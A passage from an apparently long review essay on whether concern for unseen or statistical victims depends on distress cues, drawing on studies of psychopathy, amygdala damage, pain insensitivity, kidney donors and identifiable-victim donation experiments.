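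The placebo experiments also don't separate a symbol from a distress cue as well as the term "cue-based" suggests. In Rütgen's scanner experiment, a red arrow warned volunteers that the other person was about to receive a painful shock. A few seconds later, they saw a photograph of her with a pained expression. The analysis treated everything from the arrow to the end of the shock as one event, so it can't show whether the arrow alone would have activated the insula.

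Experiments with pictures have produced conflicting results on whether a placebo also reduces the sensory part of the response. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports less activity in the posterior insula, which helps process the physical sensation of pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* reports no reduction specific to somatosensory processing.

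### Suffering with nothing to see

Before each photograph in Krishnan's experiment, participants saw a symbol that they had learned to associate with mild, moderate or severe injuries. The pattern for observed pain did not respond until the photograph appeared. This is only weak evidence against the view that an idea is enough to trigger the response, because the symbols no longer predicted the severity of the injury in the main part of the experiment. They also signalled only that a photograph was coming, whereas a famine report tells the reader that real people are suffering.

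The response to the photographs showed no sign of fading over 81 trials in a session of about an hour, even though nothing happened to the participants after they saw an injury. This seems to be evidence against rapid unlearning, but the photographs may themselves be cues, and Byrnes's argument about unlearning concerns cases in which the cue is missing. A comparable test for unseen suffering would measure whether the response declines over 81 written reports without pictures.

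A 2025 study, *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, compares a wider range of situations. Earlier researchers had found that empathy for someone excluded by others shares brain patterns with empathy for physical pain. The study adds separation from other people, pained faces, injured limbs and empathy for pain that comes from remembering an event. Memory is the most relevant to concern for absent people, because someone who remembers another person's injury has nothing painful in view, although the memory can bring back a face or a cry.

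Researchers could test whether seen and described suffering produce the same pattern of brain activity by identifying a pattern in people watching faces, then looking for it in people reading plain accounts of strangers. Some accounts would describe one person, and others would give only the number of people suffering. Each would need a control text that was equally surprising and unpleasant but did not mention suffering. The researchers would also have to ask readers whether they had pictured a face.

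Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the response was innate. Visser's volunteers had a stronger amygdala response to faces than to houses, as we might expect if humans have an innate face detector, but they had also been looking at faces all their lives. The insula's response to other people's pain doesn't settle the dispute between Heyes and the researchers she criticises either, because both sides can explain it. Studies of people with amygdala damage and people born unable to feel pain are another way to test these explanations.

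Brain activity is also a poor guide to how much someone cares. *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain* measured electrical activity from the scalp and found that people responded consistently to others' pain, but their responses did not straightforwardly reflect how empathic they were. Callous and unemotional traits were more informative. The link that Singer's team found in 2004 between brain activity and empathy scores therefore seems less dependable as a general rule.

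The laboratory that ran the placebo experiments also measured how much physical effort people would make to reduce another person's pain (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022, *Placebo analgesia reduces costly prosocial helping to lower another's pain*). The 45 people who had taken a dummy painkiller made less effort than the 45 who had not, and they chose to help less often when they could give only the smallest amount of help. This time the two groups did not differ in empathy, although people who found the other person's pain more unpleasant were more likely to help.

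That unpleasant feeling could be part of concern, or it could be personal distress. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by combining brain scans with Batson's test of whether people still help when they could easily forget the person who is suffering.

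## People with reduced or heightened responses to distress

If concern for absent people develops from reactions to cries and faces, people who have always reacted weakly to those cues should care less about absent people, and people who react strongly should care more. Researchers have looked for these differences in people with psychopathy or amygdala damage, people born unable to feel pain, and people who have donated a kidney to a stranger.

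These comparisons can easily mislead. Someone who reacts weakly to crying may react weakly to everything, learn poorly from any experience, or not look at the person crying. Years of hurting other people could also dull the reaction to their distress, in which case a lack of concern would have caused the weak reaction rather than resulted from it.

### Prisoners who react less to distress

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, deceit and impulsiveness. Researchers usually assess it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which gives up to 2 points for each of 20 traits. According to *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025), people in the general population typically score 4 or 5, and the usual threshold for clinical psychopathy is 30 out of 40.

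In *The Psychopathic Individual* (1997), Blair and his colleagues showed slides to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners while measuring their skin conductance. The psychopathic prisoners responded less to distress cues, but the groups did not differ on threatening or neutral slides. This suggests that the psychopathic prisoners did not lack emotion in general. The result fits Blair's theory that children learn from victims' distress not to hurt people.

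A more recent experiment measured heart rate, which briefly slows when something catches a person's attention. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* reports that people with few callous traits responded more to pictures of distress than to neutral pictures, while people with many did not.

However, a larger prison study found no such difference. In *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions*, Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2022) showed 88 male prisoners six-second videos of actors whose faces changed from neutral to angry, disgusted, afraid, sad or joyful. Psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well the men named the emotions, how much their skin conductance rose or how much their hearts slowed.

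This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. The men named fear correctly 96% of the time and sadness 93% of the time, which left little room for anyone to do better. Their bodies reacted to the videos, but no more to emotional faces than to neutral ones, so the experiment couldn't show whether psychopathic people react less to distress.

### How large is the difference?

Many more studies have asked people to name the emotion in a face. In 2008, Abigail Marsh and Blair combined 20 of these studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*, they found that antisocial people were worse than others at recognising fear and sadness, especially fear. But they found no difference between psychopathic and other antisocial people, so the weakness may be linked to antisocial behaviour in general.

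The deficit may not be specific to distress either. Amy Dawel and colleagues found in 2012 that people with psychopathy had trouble recognising several emotions, in voices as well as faces. The 2025 meta-analysis of 13 studies of adults also found a deficit across positive and negative emotions. In *Deficits in facial expression recognition in male adolescents*, Fairchild, Van Goozen and colleagues (2009) tested 81 boys with conduct disorder, a pattern of serious antisocial behaviour. Those with more psychopathic traits were worse at recognising fear and sadness, as Blair would expect, but also surprise.

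In the 2025 meta-analysis, people with high psychopathy were worse at recognising emotions than people with low psychopathy, by 0.24 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with low psychopathy would recognise emotions better about 57% of the time. Eight of the 13 studies gave no information about other psychiatric conditions, which might account for some of this small gap.

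Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people with high scores on Hare's psychopathy checklists have different capacities for empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises their 2025 review of 66 studies, in which 5,711 people assessed with the checklists had answered questions about their empathy or taken tests of emotion recognition. Of the 1,672 results, 89% were not statistically significant.

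Counting results in this way can hide a small difference. A study that compares 25 people with 25 others would detect a true difference of 0.24 standard deviations only about one time in eight, so we would expect most such studies to miss it. But this doesn't fully answer Larsen, because studies with more statistical power should have found more differences, and they found slightly fewer.

Questionnaires show a clearer link. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined 72 articles covering 15,016 people and found a correlation of −0.31 between psychopathy and self-reported empathy, which would mean psychopathy accounts for about 10% of the variation in self-reported empathy. Part of the link may come from overlap between the questionnaires, since someone who admits to being callous on one will probably report little concern on another.

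Some of this work also separates concern from shared feeling. PsyPost's *Researchers map the specific empathy blind spots* describes a study in which egocentric people reported less concern for others even though they shared others' feelings about as much as most people do. Callous people reported less of both. So a person can apparently share other people's emotions without caring much about their welfare, which is a problem for any theory in which the innate response to cries and faces produces concern by itself.

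Brain scans have not settled whether psychopathy comes from a poorly functioning amygdala, as Blair's later theory holds. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of scanning studies, found more amygdala activity in people with psychopathy, not less. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, found mostly null results for the frontal areas that researchers have also proposed as a cause. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* reports that about two-thirds of the findings on brain structure were null, and suggests that reviews of the field have under-reported these null results.

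### Not looking, or not learning

Mark Dadds and colleagues found in 2006 that boys with many callous traits had difficulty recognising fearful faces, but the difficulty disappeared while they followed an instruction to look at the eyes. *A Process Model Linking Physiological Arousal and Fear Recognition to Aggression* (Colasante, Jambon and colleagues, 2020) describes a later study in which 12-year-olds who were poor at recognising fear spent less time looking at the eyes of fearful faces.

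These boys could evidently recognize fear once they saw the relevant part of the face. Concern could still grow from distress cues, because a child who rarely looks at people's eyes will have fewer chances to learn how his actions affect them. But the problem might lie in Byrnes's innate detectors, which mainly direct attention to people. A fault there could leave a child able to understand distress but seldom notice it.

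Attention to the eyes can't explain everything, though. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* points out that people with psychopathy are also worse at recognising fear in a voice, where there are no eyes to look at. They even have trouble recognising which written statements, such as "I could easily hurt you", would frighten someone.

The difficulty with written statements is the finding closest to the newspaper reader's situation. It suggests that a person who responds weakly to frightened faces also has a weaker idea of fear when only words convey it, but it doesn't show that the first problem caused the second. The article argues that the amygdala helps produce an internal representation of fear, and that people with psychopathy have trouble forming this representation whether the information comes from a face, a voice or a sentence.

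Poor learning is another possible explanation. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair describes experiments in which psychopathic people learned less than others from unpleasant events such as loud noises. When experimenters counted down to an electric shock, psychopathic offenders showed a smaller and later rise in skin conductance than other offenders. The shock was a danger to the offenders themselves, so their weak responses were not limited to other people's distress.

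Some people in this group could react normally to crying but grow up callous because they learn too slowly from it. Suppose a boy's reaction is normal but his learning rate is 0.02 instead of 0.2. Under the learning rule from the first section, after five blows his idea of hitting would have an unpleasantness of about 0.1, compared with 0.67 for a typical child. Blair acknowledged that the amygdala could fail in several ways, including weak input from unpleasant events and a reduced ability to strengthen connections, and he doubted that researchers would soon be able to tell them apart.

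Blair offers some evidence that the weakness interferes with how children learn from other people's feelings. Parents who encourage empathy tend to have less antisocial children, but this does not hold for children with the emotional problems of psychopathy. A parent who says "look how sad you've made her" may be relying on a reaction the child doesn't have. But difficult children also change how their parents treat them, and a general learning problem would produce the same result.

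### Moral judgements without a victim in view

In his best-known test of psychopathic people, in 1995, Blair asked about harm they had only heard described. He compared ten psychopathic patients in secure psychiatric hospitals with ten other patients, asking whether moral offences, such as hitting, and breaches of convention would be acceptable if the person in charge allowed them.

The psychopathic patients drew little distinction between the two kinds of act. *Psychopaths and blame* notes that they tended to call everything on the list unacceptable, including hitting, no matter who allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to show the staff that they had learned society's rules. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers.

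Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to give a good impression in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They told 109 offenders in advance how many of the listed acts people consider wrong even when no rule forbids them, so an offender could no longer make a good impression by calling every act wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts. Those who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as lack of remorse, did somewhat worse.

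Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in a meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* They found a weak but statistically significant link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, and described the differences as "by no means robust".

If judging that hitting is wrong depended on an aversion learned from victims' distress, and people with psychopathy lacked that aversion, their judgements should have differed greatly from other people's. Blair could reply that people with psychopathy know the rules without feeling anything about them. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* describes an experiment in which psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas in the same way as other offenders and healthy people. The researchers concluded that psychopathic people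 can tell right from wrong but don't act accordingly.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* adds that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without emotion. The researchers asked separately about frightening people and physically hurting them. People with more psychopathic traits judged causing fear differently from others, and in earlier work they had been more willing to call it acceptable. Unlike a broken arm, fear exists only in the victim's experience, so judgements about causing it may depend more on how the thought of someone's fear affects the person judging.

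Colasante and colleagues looked for a similar process in ordinary children. They asked 150 eight-year-olds to imagine breaking various rules, and measured their skin conductance and how strongly their nervous system was calming the heart. Children whose bodies became calmer as they imagined hurting someone said they would feel less guilty about it, and so did children who needed to see a stronger expression to recognise fear. Caregivers described the children who reported less guilt as more aggressive.

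The victim in this study was imaginary, so the children's arousal could not have come from a real cry. The results fit the idea that a response to distress cues extends to imagined harm and restrains children from causing harm. But the researchers measured everything at about the same time, so aggressive children may instead have become used to other people's fear. The study also looked only at harm that children imagined causing, not at suffering they had no part in.

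### Damage to the amygdala

Reverse causation is less of a problem in studies of brain damage, because a lack of concern for others doesn't cause lesions. The best-known patient is a woman called S.M. Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could not recognise fear in pictures of faces or draw a frightened face, although she could recognise and draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones.

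In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that S.M., whose amygdala is damaged, failed to recognise fear because she seldom looked at people's eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did, but the improvement disappeared once the instruction no longer applied. She could evidently still identify a frightened face, but did not look at the eyes without being told to. This suggests that the amygdala does more to guide attention than to detect fear.

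S.M. is one person, and her difficulty concerned fear more than distress in general. We also can't tell from how well she recognised fear whether she wanted to help. A study of people with a more selective form of the same disease measured something closer to concern for absent people.

In *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025) compared five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala to 16 healthy people from similar backgrounds. This part of the amygdala helps animals learn the value of things. Each participant chose eight people and placed them on a scale of social distance, from 1 for the person they felt closest to, to 100 for a random stranger. They then decided how much of a sum of money to share with each.

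Most people give less as social distance increases, which researchers call social discounting. A common formula for it is

amount = *M* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *M* is what someone would give with no distance at all, *N* is the social distance, and *k* is how steeply generosity falls. These invented values show the effect of *k* when *M* is 100:

| Social distance (*N*) | Amount if *k* is 0.02 | Amount if *k* is 0.1 |
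|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 91 |
| 10 | 83 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 17 |
| 100 | 33 | 9 |

The people with amygdala damage gave less overall, and their giving dropped more sharply with social distance, so they gave only slightly less to a best friend but much less to a stranger. In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher adds that one of the five was an exception because she was ungenerous even to her closest friend.

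This seems to support a link between the amygdala and concern for people who are far away. Byrnes lists the amygdala as one possible site for the predictor that lets the mere thought of someone trigger a social reaction. But four of the five participants still gave generously to those closest to them, which suggests that the damage didn't simply disable that predictor. They were dividing money among people on a list, not responding to faces, so losing the predictor should have reduced their giving to close friends too.

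There are other reasons for caution. The recipients weren't in distress, so the game measured willingness to share rather than concern for suffering. If reduced empathy were responsible for the groups' different choices, differences in empathy should have explained them, but they didn't. The group also had only five people, so one exception is a fifth of it.

Earlier experiments with such patients had also seemed to show the opposite. In *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, patients gave strangers almost twice as much money as healthy people did in a trust game, in which the other player decides how much to return. Kalenscher notes that such patients send money even to partners who have failed to return any. *The Human Basolateral Amygdala Is Indispensable for Social Experiential Learning* concludes from tests of five patients that people need the basolateral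 amygdala to learn from their dealings with others.

Kalenscher suggests that without this region, people fall back on simple habits, some of which they may have formed in childhood and never revised. These habits would be to trust others in the trust game and, when dividing money, to keep it unless the recipient is someone very close to them. This could explain both results, but it is hard to test because we can infer a patient's habits only from her behavior.

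Another experiment by some of the same researchers bears more directly on suffering that people know about only as a number. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save many. Healthy people often said yes, but people with basolateral amygdala damage refused, even when thousands would die as a result.

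In Miller and Cushman's terms, these patients seem to have kept an aversion to the act of killing while giving little weight to its outcome. Van Honk and colleagues argue that choosing by predicted outcomes depends on the basolateral amygdala. Popular Science's *A social compass in the brain* reports that van Honk considers the patients he knows "kind, sweet people by nature". Their answers suggest that someone can be kind to people nearby, refuse to harm anybody, and still not be moved by a large number of lives. But a strict rule against killing would lead to the same answers, and many people without brain damage hold one.

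### Losing a response as an adult

If people need to react to distress cues only while they are learning concern, an adult who loses the reaction should keep the concern she has learned, while a child who never had it should not acquire concern. If concern for absent people instead depends on the same circuit continuing to respond to thoughts of them, damage to that circuit should reduce concern at any age.

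Evidence suggests that early and late damage to the amygdala have different effects, at least on recognising fear. S.M.'s damage began early in life, whereas patients who lose the amygdala later can recognise fearful faces normally. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* reports the suggestion that people need the amygdala to acquire knowledge about negative emotions but not to use it. This fits the attention findings, because a child who doesn't look at eyes learns less about them, whereas an adult has already learned.

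Moral knowledge differs in a similar way among people with damage to the front of the brain, depending on their age when they were injured. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was injured before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly towards other people and reasoned about moral problems like much younger children. People with similar injuries in adulthood also behave badly, but they can usually still say what would be right.

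However, knowledge is not the same as motivation. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* tested how much effort people with brain damage would make to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. As the effort increased, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex discounted rewards for the other person about 2.2 times as steeply as people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The two groups discounted their own rewards almost identically.

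So an injury can reduce people's motivation to benefit others without making them lazy in general. This fits this area's role in Blair's later theory, since the patients seem to have trouble valuing outcomes for other people. Moral knowledge may survive an injury that weakens the wish to act on it. But researchers have studied very few people with early damage, and Urbach-Wiethe disease can develop gradually through childhood, so nobody knows exactly how much its patients learned before the damage occurred.

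### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can touch a hot pan or break a bone without feeling pain. They provide a direct test of theories in which concern for others' pain starts from one's own. If Millidge is right that the response to one's own pain spills over to other people's, someone who has never been in pain should have no such response to extend to others. Heyes also expects that people must feel pain themselves to learn which sights and sounds go with it.

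In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared 12 people with this condition to healthy people. They first described situations in words and asked participants to rate how painful each would be. People with the condition gave ratings similar to everyone else's, so they had learned what hurts.

Participants then watched videos of people having painful accidents, with any sight or sound of the victim's reaction removed. People with the condition gave lower and more varied pain ratings than the other participants, and the videos upset them less. But they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as the others did.

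The missing experience therefore mattered most when there was no distress cue. People with the condition could recognize suffering from a pained face, though they had never felt pain themselves. Without a face or a cry, other people could apparently draw on memories of their own injuries, while people with the condition had to infer that someone was suffering. This supports Hoffman's account of direct association.

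Among people who have never felt pain, those who scored higher for empathy inferred more pain from accidents shown without sound, but this was not true of healthy participants. Danziger and colleagues suggest that a person with enough empathy can recognise pain they have never felt. A general disposition to care about others seems to have made up for the missing experience, which is hard to explain if concern for someone's pain can come only from having felt pain oneself.

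In *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger and colleagues scanned people with congenital insensitivity to pain while they looked at injured body parts and pained faces. Their anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, which Singer's group had linked to shared pain, responded normally. If these areas can respond to other people's pain in someone who has never felt any, activity there can't by itself show that an observer is drawing on her own experience of pain.

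These results weigh against a narrow version of Millidge's theory, but not a broader one. People who can't feel pain can still feel grief, fear, hunger and disappointment, and a shared concept of misery could extend those feelings to someone with a broken leg. Byrnes's circuit needs only a concept of displeasure, so it would also work in them. Parents and doctors have also constantly warned the patients about injuries, and may have shown alarm whenever a patient was hurt. The patients could have learned from that alarm what others learn from pain.

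### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people have surgery to give a kidney to a stranger. The donor accepts pain and some risk to help a person who may remain anonymous, which makes this one of the clearest cases of sacrifice for someone out of sight.

In *Neural and Cognitive Characteristics of Extraordinary Altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 other people. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more strongly when they saw fearful faces. People with stronger responses were better at recognising fear. Marsh sees these donors and people with psychopathy as opposite ends of a range, with most people in between.

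We would expect this finding if strong reactions to distress cues led to greater concern for absent people. Unlike the groups in most of the psychopathy studies, this group clearly differs in what its members have done for a stranger. But the comparison included only 39 people, and the meta-analysis that found no reduction in amygdala activity among people with psychopathy casts doubt on the psychopathy end of Marsh's scale.

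Later work tested whether donors value distant people more in general. Kruti Vekaria and colleagues reported in 2017 that donors' generosity fell much less with social distance than other people's did, whereas the generosity of Kalenscher's patients fell more steeply than usual. In 2023, Shawn Rhoads and colleagues scanned donors and other people while they made similar choices. The groups differed in the amygdala and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity varied with how much participants valued the other person's welfare. The researchers found no sign that donors were struggling to overcome selfishness.

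That result makes it less likely that donors act only from a sense of duty that overrides what they want. It is weaker evidence about why they value strangers. Someone might value strangers because fearful faces have always affected her strongly, or might attend closely to such faces because she already values strangers. A common cause, such as a generally warm temperament, could also produce both.

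The researchers also scanned the donors after they had donated, so the experience of giving a kidney, and the praise and attention that can follow, may have changed how they responded to other people. Scanning donors when they first volunteer, before surgery, would help. An even better study would measure responses to distress in a large group of young children and see which of them later make sacrifices for people they can't see, allowing for differences in attention, general emotion and learning.

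Even donors who care deeply about strangers usually give to one person, whose life they may picture in some detail. A kidney donor, for example, knows that the recipient has a failing organ and a family. Her decision shows that a person can care about a stranger without seeing their face, but it doesn't show that she would be equally moved by a report about 200,000 people in need.

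## Donation experiments with identified and unidentified victims

Most people have had to decide whether to answer a charity's appeal. Researchers can write one appeal about a child with a face and a name and another that contains only numbers, then compare what people give. The two appeals should raise similar amounts if adults' concern has spread to the idea of suffering, but the appeal with only numbers should raise much less if concern still depends on distress cues. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to anonymous or statistical victims.

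### Rokia and the millions

In the best-known test, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then read a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and a promise that any money would go to her. Others contained only facts, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Participants sealed whatever they wanted to give in an envelope.

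Before the letter, half the participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. In a later experiment with 159 people, some letters combined Rokia's story with the statistics.

| What people read | Average gift, first experiment | Average gift, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
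| The lesson, then statistics | $1.26 | not tested |
| The lesson, then Rokia's story | $1.36 | not tested |
| Rokia's story with the statistics | not tested | $1.43 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Arithmetic had a similar effect in another experiment. People who first answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby", gave Rokia an average of $2.34, while those who first did calculations gave her significantly less. Thinking about feelings did not increase gifts to the statistical victims.

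Small and colleagues conclude that people easily feel sympathy for one child and that careful thought can suppress it, whereas statistics produce little sympathy in the first place. If they are right, adult concern depends heavily on cues, but their measure of feelings only weakly supports the conclusion. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report reliably stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Feelings and gifts were more closely correlated in the Rokia condition (0.55) than in the other three (0.33 to 0.39), but with about 30 people in each condition, chance could easily explain the difference.

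### How large the effect looks now

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons from 13 articles, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, equivalent to a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations. Gifts in the first Rokia experiment had a standard deviation of about $2, so an effect of this size would be about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 difference observed in that experiment.

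Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same comparisons. They found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. After adjusting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002, which would correspond to a difference of less than one cent in donations. The largest experiment in the set, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

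They also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment, which FORRT's register of replications lists as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%, which corresponds to a difference in giving of only about 0.11 standard deviations.

In 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people were most willing to pay for treatment when they read about one sick child with a name, an age and a photograph. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans, participants said they would give about $3 out of an imaginary $5, whether there was one child or eight. Names and photographs did not increase the amount. But people offered less when the children were Russian, and photographs of Russian children drew smaller offers than a description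 without a photograph. Many people chose the $5 maximum, which could have hidden some differences.

For an ordinary appeal, the average effect is probably between zero and 0.1 standard deviations, and the reanalysis estimate is very close to zero. A particular photograph might still move people a great deal, because the effect could vary widely between appeals. Lee and Feeley found a slightly larger effect when the appeal included a picture (0.07) than when it did not (0.01), but the difference was not statistically significant.

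### A particular person, a face and a sad expression

Rokia's letter differed from the statistics in many ways at once. It presented a single victim with a face, a name and an age, and it specified exactly where the money would go.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed almost all identifying details about the victim. In their game, some players lost their money, and those who had kept theirs could give some to a victim they knew only by number. They gave more if that number had already been drawn than if it was about to be drawn. In a second experiment, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity's letter said that the family "has been selected" than when it said "will be selected", though neither letter said which family it was.

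No innate detector could respond to the difference between "has been" and "will be", so these people must have been responding to a belief in their world models that a definite person was waiting for help. If the result is right, part of the identifiable victim effect does not depend on cues. Lee and Feeley left this article out of their meta-analysis, so we can't judge the result's reliability from their estimate or from the reanalysis.

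Showing a victim's face adds a cue that an innate detector could respond to. Genevsky, Västfjäll and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, asked people to give money to orphans, some shown in photographs and others only as silhouettes. People gave more to the orphans whose faces they could see. The photographs increased activity in many brain areas that process faces and emotion, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens, which responds when people expect something good, predicted the larger gifts.

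The larger gifts were associated with pleasant excitement, not with unpleasant feelings. This does not fit well with the theory that a face prompts giving by causing distress, which predicts that more distressed people would give more. A face may instead make people look forward to helping. However, Genevsky and colleagues compared a face with no face, not a sad face with a happy one.

In *The Face of Need*, Small and Verrochi (2009) tested whether a child's facial expression affects donations. They gave 151 students and university staff $10 each and a flier for a children's cancer charity, with a photograph of a healthy kindergarten pupil looking sad, happy or neutral. The average gift was $2.49 for the sad face, $1.37 for the happy one and $1.38 for the neutral one. About 77% of people gave something when the child looked sad, compared with 52% in each of the other groups. Among those who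 gave, the expression made no difference to the amount, so the sad face seems to have led people to give who would otherwise have given nothing.

In their next experiment, people felt sadder when they saw the sad face, and those who felt sadder also reported more sympathy. The researchers think that people catch the child's sadness and then feel sympathy. But they asked about sympathy before sadness, so the sympathy may have caused some of the sadness. Sadness alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce sympathy, because in another experiment, people who had just written about sad things in their own lives felt no more sympathy for the children than people who had written about happy things.

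Their third experiment, with 483 people, is the most relevant to the newspaper reader, because it set a face against words. Some participants also read that the boy in the photograph had advanced cancer. These are the sympathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of people who had only a two-digit number to remember:

| | Smiling boy | Sad boy |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 2.52 | 3.34 |
| Photograph and description of his illness | 3.64 | 3.56 |

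Once people had read about the illness, the boy's expression no longer affected their sympathy, and a smiling boy with a description drew at least as much sympathy as a sad boy without one. So a description can replace a sad expression, at least when a face is present. When people had to keep a seven-digit number in mind, the sad face increased sympathy even if they had read the description. Small and Verrochi suggest that the reaction to the face is automatic, and that weighing the details of an illness takes attention. This would help explain why someone skimming a newspaper reacts more to a picture than to the story below it.

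Sad faces may not raise more money in general. *The impact of facial emotional expression on the effectiveness of charitable advertisements* (Kang, Leliveld and Ferraro, 2022) reports five studies with 2,141 people. According to a summary for fundraisers, *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (Koutsoupia, 2026), distressed faces did not significantly increase giving compared with happy or neutral ones. They raised sympathy but also made people feel that the charity was manipulating them, and the two effects cancelled out. An experiment that measures only donations can therefore miss a real reaction to a cue.

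A well-known case outside the laboratory fits the idea that concern fades without cues and returns with them. In 2015, newspapers printed a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a small Syrian boy who had drowned. People who had seemed unmoved by reports of hundreds of thousands of deaths in Syria suddenly appeared to care much more, but their new concern faded fairly quickly. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the boy's body in the photograph and how much to everybody talking about it.

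### From one victim to eight

*Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people helped less when there were more victims, which researchers call compassion fade. If they were responding to the amount of suffering, they would be expected to help more. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) suggest that the decline may begin with the second victim. They reversed it by describing several victims more as a single unit.

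The large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment found neither a decline nor an increase in donations when there were eight children instead of one. Giving $3 in both cases works out at about 38 cents per child for the group of eight. That is still striking, but it isn't necessarily a failure of feeling, because someone who has decided that $3 is a reasonable gift to a good cause would give the same either way.

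One explanation for compassion fade is that feelings weaken as the number of victims grows. A single child is easy to picture and holds attention, whereas a crowd doesn't bring any one person to mind. We would expect this if the thought of suffering moves people only through an imagined face.

Another explanation is that people doubt they can make a difference. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of millions. Rokia is a group of one, so helping her seems to solve the whole problem. Adding the statistics may have reduced gifts to her by reminding people of everyone they weren't helping. This can't explain why arithmetic about moving objects, which had nothing to do with hunger, also reduced gifts to her.

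The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed in 2011 that a large group might arouse strong compassion, but that people who expect this to cost them money or distress them could deliberately suppress it. In their experiment, 120 people read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, in western Sudan. Those who knew they would be asked how much they would donate felt less compassion for eight children than for one. Those who only had to rate their feelings felt more compassion for the eight.

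Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated this experiment with 1,177 people and did not find the same effect. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had told them about the donation question, and their mood fell further after seeing eight. The amounts they said they would donate did not differ reliably. The study wasn't a very good test of deliberate restraint, though, because about 59% of those who hadn't been told about the donation question expected a request for money anyway, compared with 67% of those who had.

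The replication doesn't fit the weaker-feeling explanation either, though two of the researchers, Slovic and Västfjäll, had argued for it. But compassion rose by only about 0.3 standard deviations when participants saw eight children's faces instead of one, and the extra faces gave them more cues to respond to. So we can't infer from the experiment what happens when the number rises from 2,000 to 200,000 and there are no faces.

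Some fundraisers use a method called unit asking, in which they ask donors how much they would give to help one child, and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This makes the number of children harder to ignore. It might also work by making donors think of a single child. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* points out that the original experiment included a picture of one child.

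### Avoiding a feeling that hurts

Cameron has evidence beyond the Darfur experiment for his broader claim that people often avoid empathy because they expect it to be demanding. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds empathy related to anticipated emotional effort* (2016), he and his colleagues asked 173 people to read about a homeless man and told them that they would then watch a distressing video of him asking for help. Some read that he had lost his home because of drug addiction, and others because of an illness he could not control. Those who read about the addiction expected helping him to be more exhausting. They also attributed fewer human qualities to him, including the capacity to feel fear and pain, and the expected exhaustion explained part of this difference.

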